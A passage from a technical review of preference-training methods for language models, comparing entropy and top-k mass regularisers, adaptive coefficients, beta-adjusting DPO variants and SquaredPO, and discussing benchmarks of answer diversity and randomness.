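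The anchor did not hold entropy constant. With a coefficient of 0.001, it had little effect on the usual decline. With 0.005, entropy stayed high early on, rose slightly between steps 50 and 80, and then settled at a lower level that was still above that of the other methods. A squared penalty is weak near its target, so training can move entropy some distance away before the penalty is strong enough to stop it. An adaptive coefficient would keep rising until entropy returned to the target.

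Shen's method, AEnt, uses an adaptive coefficient and computes entropy over a reduced set of tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.0% on six maths benchmarks with GRPO, 45.2% with an ordinary entropy bonus and 46.8% with AEnt. A DeepSeek model of the same size averaged 61.6% with GRPO, 62.5% with the ordinary bonus and 64.4% with AEnt. AEnt used 7 to 9% more computing time per update, but it matched GRPO's best score in fewer GPU-hours than GRPO needed (35 compared with 57 for the Qwen model, and 186 compared with 237 for the DeepSeek model). AEnt took longer to reach its own best score than GRPO took to reach its best.

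It is less clear which part of AEnt produced the gain. Adaptive and constant coefficients gave similar test scores in Shen's comparison. With the constant coefficient, entropy rose sharply midway and the model wrote longer answers with repeated reasoning, so adaptation mainly kept answers shorter. Shen's formula also leaves out only the least likely 33% or 25% of tokens. If those percentages count tokens rather than probability, about 100,000 tokens remain for a Qwen model. The junk-token example has as many, so this restriction alone would not prevent the leak.

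Shen's theory supports using a much smaller set of tokens. It gives an upper bound on how much an entropy bonus can reduce expected reward. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens and shrinks as more responses are optimal. The logarithm is about 12 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 2.3 for ten tokens. In a simulation with 100,000 actions, an ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 were optimal, but not when only one was. Shen did not extend the analysis to the smaller set, which could exclude a good token.

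### Choosing the target

The published entropy targets are hard to reuse. He and colleagues aimed for 0.2. Shen used a band of 0.15 to 0.24 for one model and 0.35 to 0.62 for the other. These values are probably in nats, the usual unit in such software, which would make 0.2 equal to 0.29 bits. He and colleagues calculated entropy over the whole vocabulary, while Shen used a reduced one. All the targets are for models doing maths or code reasoning, where most tokens are nearly certain, so a target for general conversation would probably have to be higher.

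Using the model's starting entropy as the target, as SIREN does, avoids having to pick a number and adapts the target to the model and the data. In DPO, the natural equivalent is the reference model's entropy. A developer could require the trained model to keep, say, 80% of it at each position. The floor would then be near zero for a digit in a calculation and high at the start of a story. This would need one extra number per position from the reference model. But it assumes that the reference model's distribution was about right, and preference training may be useful partly because that distribution was too broad.

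A higher score after adding an entropy bonus does not prove that the model's entropy was too low, because gains have been reported from pushing entropy in either direction. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, trained 13,440 models and report that ten steps of training only to reduce entropy, on one unlabelled example, could match or beat reinforcement learning with thousands of examples. *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, an undated laboratory note, discusses an experiment in which raising entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved a small Qwen maths model's score on MATH-500 by 27.4%. *What Broke & Why* also reports runs in which low entropy was productive, and advises reading entropy together with validation results.

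### What changes with fixed preference pairs

In reinforcement learning, the trainer measures entropy on responses the model generates itself. In DPO, the trainer measures it at each position in recorded responses. If another model or a person wrote those responses, many positions follow text that the trained model would never have produced. The model could satisfy an entropy floor at those positions and still have very narrow distributions in its own answers. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 1-bit floor would be far above the median entropy of its own answers but well below that of web pages, so a floor measured on the web pages would never take effect.

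Recorded text can also mislead in the other direction. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning and linked the loss of existing abilities to low-probability tokens at low-entropy positions, where the model is confident of a different continuation. An entropy floor would make the model less certain at these positions, whether its prediction was a mistake or merely differed from the recorded writer's choice.

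A developer can reduce the mismatch by measuring entropy on text the model writes. For example, the model could answer 64 prompts with 200 tokens each every 50 steps, and the controller could use the entropy of those answers to set the coefficient. The answers would total 12,800 tokens, or 2% of the 640,000 that the trainer processes in 50 steps of 32 pairs. Generating a token takes longer than scoring one, so training time would increase by more than 2%. The penalty would still act on the recorded positions, and a larger coefficient might not change the model's own answers enough.

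With fixed pairs, a developer can apply an entropy or mass penalty along rejected responses as well as preferred ones, because the penalty doesn't require a correct token. This is an advantage over the NLL term, which acts only along preferred responses because it requires a token to push up. The trainer already computes the logits along rejected responses, where the downward push can cause squeezing.

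The usual argument for an entropy floor in reinforcement learning is weaker in DPO. Shen proves that, under a simplified model, the gradient of expected reward is at most twice the entropy, so a model that has lost its entropy stops learning. This limit does not apply to DPO, because the training responses do not depend on what the model samples. An entropy floor is therefore worth using in DPO only if it improves the model's outputs.

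The coefficients from reinforcement learning do not carry over either. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO lowers the logit of a rejected token with a probability of 0.5 by 0.025 per unit of step size. In the example with probabilities of 0.91 and 0.01, an entropy penalty in bits with a coefficient of 0.05 lowers the leading token's logit by a similar amount, 0.027. But if the trainer averages entropy over 200 positions, the reduction at each one is only 0.00013. As with the NLL term, a coefficient means little unless the developer says whether the penalty is summed or averaged over positions.

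### The nearest penalties tested inside DPO

Several methods regulate individual tokens in DPO by their distance from the reference model, not by entropy or top-k mass. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) builds its objective from a KL penalty at each token, partly to maintain diversity. The penalty discourages a token from rising far above its reference probability, but it also discourages useful increases in entropy. *Se-DPO* (2026) varies the strength of the KL penalty between positions. It also finds that DPO's implicit reward for a token is less reliable where the reference model's entropy is high, which is a reason to treat uncertain positions differently. However, the method does not steer entropy towards a target.

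*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) comes closest to a direct penalty on over-prioritised tokens. It takes the response that the reference model would write by always choosing its most likely token, and lowers that response's probability under the trained model. The penalty applies only to pairs where the trained model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. One version has the loss

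$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log(1 - p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th of the response's $n$ tokens. At each position, this lowers the token's logit in proportion to $p_t$. The push is therefore strongest when the token has nearly all the probability, which is where the entropy gradient almost disappears.

This makes it better at breaking up an existing concentration, but also cruder. It has no target, so while it applies, it keeps lowering a token's probability even if the distribution is already broad or the token is correct. It also acts on tokens that dominated before preference training, whereas Shi and colleagues were concerned with tokens that come to dominate during it. A developer could apply the same loss only to tokens whose probability has risen far above its reference value, and stop once top-10 entropy is back above its floor.

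## What do these limits cost on tasks that need broad or narrow outputs?

A floor on top-k mass can harm tasks with many good answers. Shi and colleagues cautioned about such tasks, giving the example of a request for a random number between 0 and 10. A floor on token entropy can harm tasks with only one good answer.

### A random number and a factual answer

Suppose each of the eleven numbers is a single token. A model that picks uniformly gives each one a probability of 1/11, so the entropy over the whole vocabulary is $\log_2 11$, or 3.46 bits. The ten most likely tokens have a total probability of 10/11, or 0.909, so a floor of 0.95 on top-10 mass penalises a model that does what the user asked.

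Training would meet this floor by making one of the numbers less likely than the others. A gradient step of size 1 on the top-ten mass lowers the logit of the number outside the top ten by 0.083 and raises each of the others by 0.008. That number is now the least likely, so the next step lowers it again. The model reaches the floor when this number has a probability of 0.05 and the others have 0.095 each. The result is far worse for a random number between 1 and 100, where ten numbers end up with 0.095 each and the other ninety with less than 0.001 each. A larger k doesn't remove the problem, since 100 equally likely numbers have a top-50 mass of only 0.5.

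The effect also depends on the tokeniser. If it splits "10" into "1" and "0", a fair model's first token is "1" with probability 2/11 and each of the other nine digits with probability 1/11. Ten tokens then hold all the probability, so the mass floor does no harm.

An entropy floor causes trouble where only one token is correct. Suppose the correct token has probability $p$ and nine others share the rest equally. The top-10 entropy is

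$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{9}$$

and it reaches 1 bit at $p \approx 0.865$. An equal split among the other nine gives the most entropy for a given $p$, so a 1-bit floor caps the correct token at about 0.865 if the top ten tokens hold all the probability. A model that knows the answer would have to get it wrong 13.5% of the time.

Such errors add up, so a model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.865 copies a ten-digit phone number correctly only 23% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5, as Shi and colleagues did, would raise this to 97%, and always choosing the most likely token would eliminate the errors. How much an entropy floor reduces accuracy therefore depends on how the developer samples from the model. It also depends on the penalty's strength, because a weak penalty may leave entropy below the floor.

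The same entropy floor does little to even out the answers when a model is asked for a random number. A model that answers "7" with a probability of 0.865 and splits the rest evenly among nine other numbers also has 1 bit of entropy, so it meets the floor.

### Why averaging over tokens does not help

A developer might instead set the floor on the average entropy of a response, so that some positions can stay narrow if others are broad. But the average doesn't show which positions are broad. Suppose a 200-token answer has 20 positions where many words would do and 180 where only one would. If entropy is 5 bits at each of the 20 and zero at the rest, the average is 0.5 bits. The average is the same if entropy falls to 1 bit at each of the 20 and rises to about 0.44 bits at each of the 180. The model would then be more repetitive and less accurate, but it would still meet a 0.5-bit floor.

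The DPO loss may not protect the fixed positions either. If the two responses in a pair begin with the same words, the log-probabilities of those words cancel in the margin, so training could flatten the distribution over a name or date in that opening without directly raising the loss. An NLL term would penalise this change because it applies to every token of the preferred response.

A floor on average top-k mass acts mainly on positions where the distribution is broad. If $M$ is the top-k mass at a position, its gradient with respect to the top-k logits sums to $M(1-M)$. This is 0.083 for the random number, where $M$ is 0.909, and 0.001 where $M$ is 0.999. If stray tokens elsewhere in the response pull the average below the floor, the penalty still narrows the random-number distribution.

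### How fine-tuning affects randomness

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested almost the same request that Shi and colleagues mention. They asked Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. They compared the base model, which has had only pretraining, with four fine-tuned versions: Meta's own Llama-Instruct and three models from the open Tulu 3 recipe, taken after its SFT, DPO and final reinforcement learning stages.

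The base models' answers were not perfectly uniform, and "7" was the most common. But the fine-tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times further from uniform on a chi-squared statistic. Llama-Instruct answered "7" most of the time. Among the fine-tuned models, the SFT version was closest to uniform, and the 70-billion-parameter models were further from uniform than the smaller ones.

When West and Potts asked models for ten numbers in a row, the numbers were spread more evenly overall, but the fine-tuned models most often gave ten different numbers. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain no repeats only about once in 650 attempts. The base models most often gave three repeats, as fair draws do.

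Predictability is a serious weakness in a game with an opponent. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game with seven hiding places. The opponent was a program that could read the model's next-token probabilities and chose the best reply. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
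|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tulu | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

In all four columns, the score falls after SFT and again after DPO. After DPO, the program found the smaller model in 75% of rounds. The fall after SFT is larger in the hiding game, and the fall after DPO is larger in rock-paper-scissors. Preference training therefore seems to contribute to the loss of randomness, but a regulariser that acts only during DPO could not undo the loss from SFT.

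West and Potts also tested whether low entropy alone was the problem with the fine-tuned models. They raised the sampling temperature of each 8-billion-parameter model until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The numbers it produced were still less uniform than the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to tokens that were not valid answers. Raising the temperature differs from applying an entropy penalty during training, but the result shows that a model can have enough entropy and still have the wrong distribution.

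In a small test, people compared four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter models on four topics, with five poems each from the base model, Llama-Instruct and full Tulu. On all four topics, the base model wrote the poem judged most original, but never the one judged most pleasant. People's overall preferences had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a moderate one with pleasantness (0.34). If the people who label preference pairs have similar tastes, the labels themselves will discourage unusual answers. With only four topics, this evidence is suggestive at best.

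### Benchmarks of varied answers

Unlike requests for random numbers, most open-ended requests have no known correct distribution of answers. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,100 prompts that invite different answers, such as requests for a riddle or an African capital. They sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models at a temperature of 1 and counted how many were meaningfully distinct. Two answers were distinct only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names did not qualify. A small classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs made these judgements. Its accuracy on 100 other pairs was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix, so small differences between models mean little.

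They also calculated a utility score out of 10. A reward model rates each answer, but repeated answers score zero. Each answer counts for 20% less than the one before, because a user may stop asking. A model that gave a perfect answer and then repeated it nine times would score 2.2. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
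| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers but scored lower on utility than GPT-4o, which gave fewer than half as many distinct answers. A developer who tuned a regulariser to maximise variety alone could end up with a less useful model. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The benchmark did not compare them with their base versions, so it doesn't measure how much variety preference training removed.

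Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts. Their answers were more varied than those GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave when asked repeatedly. But when the models could see their own earlier answers and had to give a different one, all three roughly matched the human group's variety. The models could produce the less common answers but rarely did so without that instruction. This ability doesn't help when separate users each ask once and all get the same answer.

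In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured similarity on a larger scale. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations and sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 of them. They compared pairs of answers using embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

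Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Pairs of answers to unrelated requests have a median similarity of 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar because they share a topic, vocabulary and format. When they measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, the median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In the *Artificial Hivemind* data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, about two to three times that share, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but less than the original comparison suggested. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the figure for unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

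Neither study has a human baseline, which matters because people also converge on some answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but people have made the same comparison since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but dropped the data because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

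Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from reward models and other automatic judges. Agreement dropped when they kept only answers that people rated about equally. Some of this drop is expected, since correlations tend to fall when ratings vary less. Still, developers often use such judges to label preference pairs. If a judge marks one of two equally good answers as rejected, DPO trains the model against that answer even though it is no worse than the other.

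### Different words for the same idea

A response's meaning depends on its text, so the entropy of the whole response splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\text{response}) = H(\text{idea}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{idea})$$

Wording usually contributes much more entropy than the choice of answer. Suppose a model recommends one of eight cars with equal probability, in a 200-token answer with an average entropy of 1 bit per token. The total is 200 bits, of which the choice of car accounts for 3. If the model starts recommending the same car every time but varies its wording as much as before, the average falls only to 0.985 bits. An entropy floor would do little to prevent this, and training could offset the drop with a few extra synonyms.

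One *NoveltyBench* prompt is a request for the best car to buy in 2023. In five published samples, GPT-4o always recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid but worded each answer differently. The eight human answers were all different cars.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar gap when they reworded the request for a metaphor. They tested five new wordings on 12 topics, with 15 models and 50 answers per combination. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective rank of each model's answers, a measure of how many directions their embeddings spread in, from 17.4 to 28.9 on average. But the effective number of ideas, as labelled by another language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeller could classify. The idea count is uncertain because the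 labeller failed to classify 20% of the answers to the original request and about 40% or more under the strongest rewordings.

A developer who wants varied ideas therefore has to sample whole answers and group them by meaning, at least as an occasional check.

### Learning breadth from examples

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing an entropy target by training on many samples from the same distribution. The data cover more than 90 tasks, including survey answers from different people, poems in a set form and random draws. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by several outputs in random order, and the loss is the ordinary negative log-likelihood of the outputs.

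This loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of the data. If the data contain the eleven numbers equally often, a model that gives each the same probability has an average loss of 3.46 bits. A model that gives "7" a probability of 0.865 and splits the rest equally among the other ten has an average loss of 5.67 bits. If every example has the same answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. The same training can produce a broad distribution for the random number and a narrow one for the factual answer if the data contain enough samples of each.

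Sorensen and colleagues applied the method to pretrained Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They drew 100 outputs for each of 22 tasks whose outputs a program could check, and counted the distinct valid ones. The table gives the average across the three models.

| Prompt | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
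| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

The pretrained and instruction-tuned models both did badly on the first row. Fewer than 20% of the pretrained models' outputs were valid. The instruction-tuned models produced valid outputs more than 70% of the time but kept repeating them. After Spectrum Tuning, over 60% of outputs were valid, and about half of those were unique. The count of unique outputs treats any difference in spelling or wording as a new output, so it overstates the variety of ideas on some tasks. The Gemma model still had an advantage when people judged answers to 100 *NoveltyBench* prompts and the benchmark's classifier removed duplicates.

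Spectrum Tuning also improved the match to known distributions. For draws from an urn with described contents, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.185 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model, 0.071 for the pretrained one and 0.021 after Spectrum Tuning. However, on standard tests with one correct answer, the Spectrum-tuned models performed about as well as the pretrained models and generally worse than the instruction-tuned ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models, one for the best single answer and another for a full range of answers.

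### Language mixing and broken formats

In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) distinguish between isolated foreign words, whole lines in the wrong language, and complete answers in it. They found severe language confusion in Llama Instruct and Mistral models. The link that Shi and colleagues draw between language mixing and flat distributions concerns isolated words, which a model is more likely to insert when many tokens remain available for sampling.

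Even a small chance of using the wrong language at each position adds up over a long answer. If that chance is 0.5%, 63% of 200-token answers will contain at least one wrong-language word. A floor on top-k mass could help if these words are outside the top k, but the English translation of an Arabic word may well be among the model's ten most likely tokens. It would then count towards the mass floor just as a legitimate token would, and an entropy floor would favour it over the already dominant Arabic word.

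Later work suggests that flatness is only part of the cause. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) traces unintended language switches to specific "confusion points" in the text and to neurons in the network's last layers. Editing selected neurons reduced confusion while preserving the model's general competence. If the problem arises at only a few positions, a penalty applied at every position also affects those that don't need correcting.

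Stray tokens do even more damage in code and structured data. Suppose a tool call contains 30 brackets, quotation marks and other tokens that must be exactly right. If each has a probability of 0.999, the model writes all 30 correctly 97% of the time. At 0.99 it does so 74% of the time, and at 0.865 only 1%. If nine other tokens share the remaining probability equally, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to an entropy of 0.11 bits. Even an entropy floor this low would break about a quarter of the calls at a temperature of 1.

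Yu and colleagues' coding agents showed the same sensitivity, doing worse at high sampling temperatures. Sorensen and colleagues' models often ignored exact requirements such as "In five words". This may be because they were built on pretrained models without chat training, rather than because of their higher entropy. Exact outputs can also suffer without an entropy penalty, as in Yuan's 30-point loss in routing accuracy.

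### Setting different targets for different outputs

A single target for all data will therefore be wrong for some of it. The developer could instead set one for each task, such as a low entropy floor for maths and a high one for fiction, which is easy when the training data come in labelled sets. But a task-level target still averages over positions within each output that need different amounts of entropy. The digits in a maths solution are fixed while the wording of the explanation can vary, and a story may have to include a given name or date.

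Setting an entropy target for each prompt would allow varied answers to a request for a random number and a single answer to a question about the capital of Australia, even within the same dataset. The developer would first have to identify which prompts allow several answers. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o for this. In a check of 100 prompts, half of which GPT-4o had accepted as allowing several answers, it agreed with human labels on 85%. A wrong label could impose a high entropy floor on a question with one answer.

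Some prompts also have no agreed target for how varied the answers should be. Zhang and colleagues note that one person asked repeatedly for the best car will probably name the same one each time, while a group of people will name many. A developer has to decide whether the model should behave like the person or the group. Zhang and colleagues add that users need consistent answers to medical or legal questions.

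Position-level entropy targets fit the problem best. When a model simulates a fair 20-sided die and writes "You rolled a 14", the target should be 4.3 bits at the number and almost zero at the word before it. But a developer can't label millions of positions by hand. Collecting several good answers to each prompt helps at the first word, but the answers diverge after a few words, leaving only one recorded continuation for each context.

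A floor at 80% of the reference model's entropy adapts to every position, but it inherits any flaws in that model's distribution. West and Potts found that the smaller Tulu model's score in the hiding game had already fallen from 33.8 to −18.2 before DPO began, and a target based on the SFT model would help preserve that loss. If the reference model nearly always answers "7", 80% of its entropy is still close to zero. A penalty like SIREN's anchor, which penalises increases in entropy as well as decreases, would then make it harder for DPO to correct the bias.

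Using the pretrained model's entropy instead would avoid the effects of SFT, but much of that entropy is unrelated to the task. When Sorensen and colleagues described a task without giving examples, pretrained models put only about half their probability on valid answers. A chat model held to the same entropy might spread its probability over text that does not answer the question, as West and Potts's models did at high temperatures.

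## Do adaptive regularisers do better than simpler remedies?

No known experiment compares the regularisers that Shi and colleagues proposed with simpler remedies. The closest broad test covers other changes to the DPO loss. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with plain DPO and 19 variants, and no variant did significantly better than plain DPO.

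### Twenty versions of DPO

The preference pairs came from the model's own solutions to GSM8K training problems. Li ran each variant with five random seeds, keeping the software, optimiser and learning rate the same, and tested the models on 1,319 problems, with each model always choosing the most likely token. The table gives some of the results. ORPO combines a preference term with the SFT loss, and SimPO averages log-probabilities over the response's tokens. Neither uses a reference model.

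| Variant | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Conservative DPO | 50.72 | 1.89 | +0.96 | 0.49 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| β-DPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

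With 19 comparisons, at least one will often reach p = 0.05 by chance, so Li lowered the threshold to 0.05/19, or 0.0026. Only SimPO differed from DPO at that threshold, and it did worse. The two best variants both keep the preferred response likely. ORPO does this with an SFT loss, and DPO-Positive penalises the model when the response's probability falls below its probability under the reference model. This agrees with the earlier evidence that an NLL term helps on GSM8K.

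Li advises developers to use plain DPO and estimates the effect of the loss function at about one point, but five seeds are too few to support that estimate. With this much variation between runs, a variant would need to lead DPO by nearly 6 points to pass the threshold. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for DPO-Positive's gain is about 0.8 to 6.9 points, so the benefit could be substantial. For β-DPO, which changes $\beta$ during training, the interval is about −9.3 to 1.3 points, so a large benefit is unlikely in this setting.

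Li states that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. If runs vary as much as the DPO runs did, achieving that would take about 80 runs of each method, even without the stricter threshold. At roughly 20 minutes a run and Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour, the 160 runs needed to compare one variant with DPO would cost about $160.

A software fault also meant that the seed did not change the order of the training data, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs. Identical models should give identical answers under this test, yet Li reports some variation in accuracy for every variant. Different parts of the paper give DPO's own accuracy at this size as 49.76%, 49.08% and 51.18%. These gaps are small, but many of the differences between variants are also small.

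### Other model sizes

Li compared only a few of the methods at other model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter models used LoRA adapters. In most columns of the next table, an answer must be in a set format to count as correct, but in the last column a correct number counts in any format.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | not given |
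| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO's rise from last place to first at 7 billion parameters, which Li emphasises, depends on the answer format. When answers in any format count, SimPO ranks fourth of the five trained models, 4 points behind DPO. The answer format also explains the low scores at 3 billion parameters. The untrained model scored 62.9% when any format counted, and training with SFT, DPO or SimPO reduced its score to between 40% and 45%.

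On MATH, the five methods that Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another. With 5,000 problems, the standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, so these differences mean little. Li did not test DPO-Positive or β-DPO at other sizes or on MATH. Throughout the study, Li scored only the model's most likely answer, so the results cannot show how a regulariser affects the variety of answers.

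### Rules that change β

β-DPO (2024) adapts $\beta$ to the quality and difficulty of the data. ε-DPO (2025) perturbs $\beta$ slightly for each pair and raises or lowers it according to how the model's preference responds. In both, as *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* notes, $\beta$ depends on the current model as well as the pair, and the developer has an extra setting to choose.

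Changing $\beta$ for a pair differs from giving the pair more weight. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves this from the DPO gradient, which weights each pair by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The table shows this weight at three values of the margin $\Delta$.

| Margin $\Delta$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
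| 40 | 0.0060 | 0.0018 | 0.00007 |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2 makes the push four times as strong at the start of training but about 90 times weaker at a margin of 40, so the same change can speed up learning on one pair and nearly stop it on another. A rule that sets $\beta$ from the current model also creates a feedback loop, because $\beta$ affects the model. This loop might explain why β-DPO was so unstable in Li's experiment, although Li did not test that explanation.

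SP²DPO avoids the loop by fixing each pair's $\beta$ before training. Other language models rate, from 0 to 1, the quality gap between the two responses and their confidence in that judgement. The product of the two ratings sets $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.3. In the default version, three models each rate every pair under three prompts, which takes about 540,000 calls for the 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs.

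He and colleagues compared this with DPO at the best of three fixed values of $\beta$, and with a control that gave each pair a random $\beta$. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Fixed $\beta$, best of three | Random $\beta$ | SP²DPO, default | SP²DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 6.02 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08 | 39.35 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
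| Mistral-7B | 32.57 | not given | not given | 31.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80 | 32.02 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The default version beat random values on all three models tested with both, so the ratings seem to contain useful information. But it did not beat a well-chosen fixed $\beta$ on any of those three. The best version beat the fixed $\beta$ on two of the four models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points.

### SquaredPO

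SquaredPO, the method in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, gets its adaptive $\beta$ by replacing the KL penalty on drift from the reference model with a different one. The KL penalty averages $t\log t$ over the reference model's responses, where $t = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This function is lowest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37.

The paper proves that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers every possible response or only the recorded ones. If it covers only the recorded ones, and some unrecorded response has at least as high a reward, the best solution cuts each recorded response to 37% of its reference probability or less. SquaredPO uses $\frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$ instead, which is lowest at $t = 1$, so the penalty no longer favours this cut. The resulting loss is DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response:

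$$\beta(y) = \beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, a response that becomes $e^4$, or about 55, times less likely has an effective $\beta$ of 0.55. The same rule applies to the rejected response, which makes the loss level off early. If the preferred response keeps its reference probability, the rejected response's log-probability must fall by 220 under DPO before the model predicts the recorded preference with 90% confidence, but only by about 4 under SquaredPO.

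The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs to summarise Reddit posts. Of the preferred responses whose probability had fallen after the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. For a small Qwen2 model trained on UltraFeedback, the shares were 35.57% and 1.64%. Continued decline was therefore nearly universal under DPO only in the first setting, but it was less common under SquaredPO in both.

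The table gives win rates in per cent against the starting model, with GPT-4 as the judge. χPO is an earlier method that adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO prevented the collapse but barely improved on the starting model. DPO after one epoch scored highest in the table, though its lead is too small to be significant. On this task, a developer could have avoided the damage just as well by stopping DPO at that point. SquaredPO is more useful when nobody knows in advance how long a run should last.

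All three methods in the same experiment had an adapter dropout rate of 0.05 in their settings, and DPO still got much worse. If the training library did not switch this dropout off, a small constant rate is not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

### Importance weighting

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute over-optimisation to the use of a fixed dataset. Near the start of training, where $\Delta$ is small, the DPO loss on a pair is approximately

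$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\Delta^2$$

The $\Delta$ term widens the margin, and the $\Delta^2$ term limits how far it widens. If the current model generates the responses, the average gradient of $\Delta^2$ is proportional to the gradient of the KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, this holds only while the model is close to its reference. After that, the $\Delta^2$ term can lower the probability of both responses in a recorded pair and shift probability to responses that no annotator has rated.

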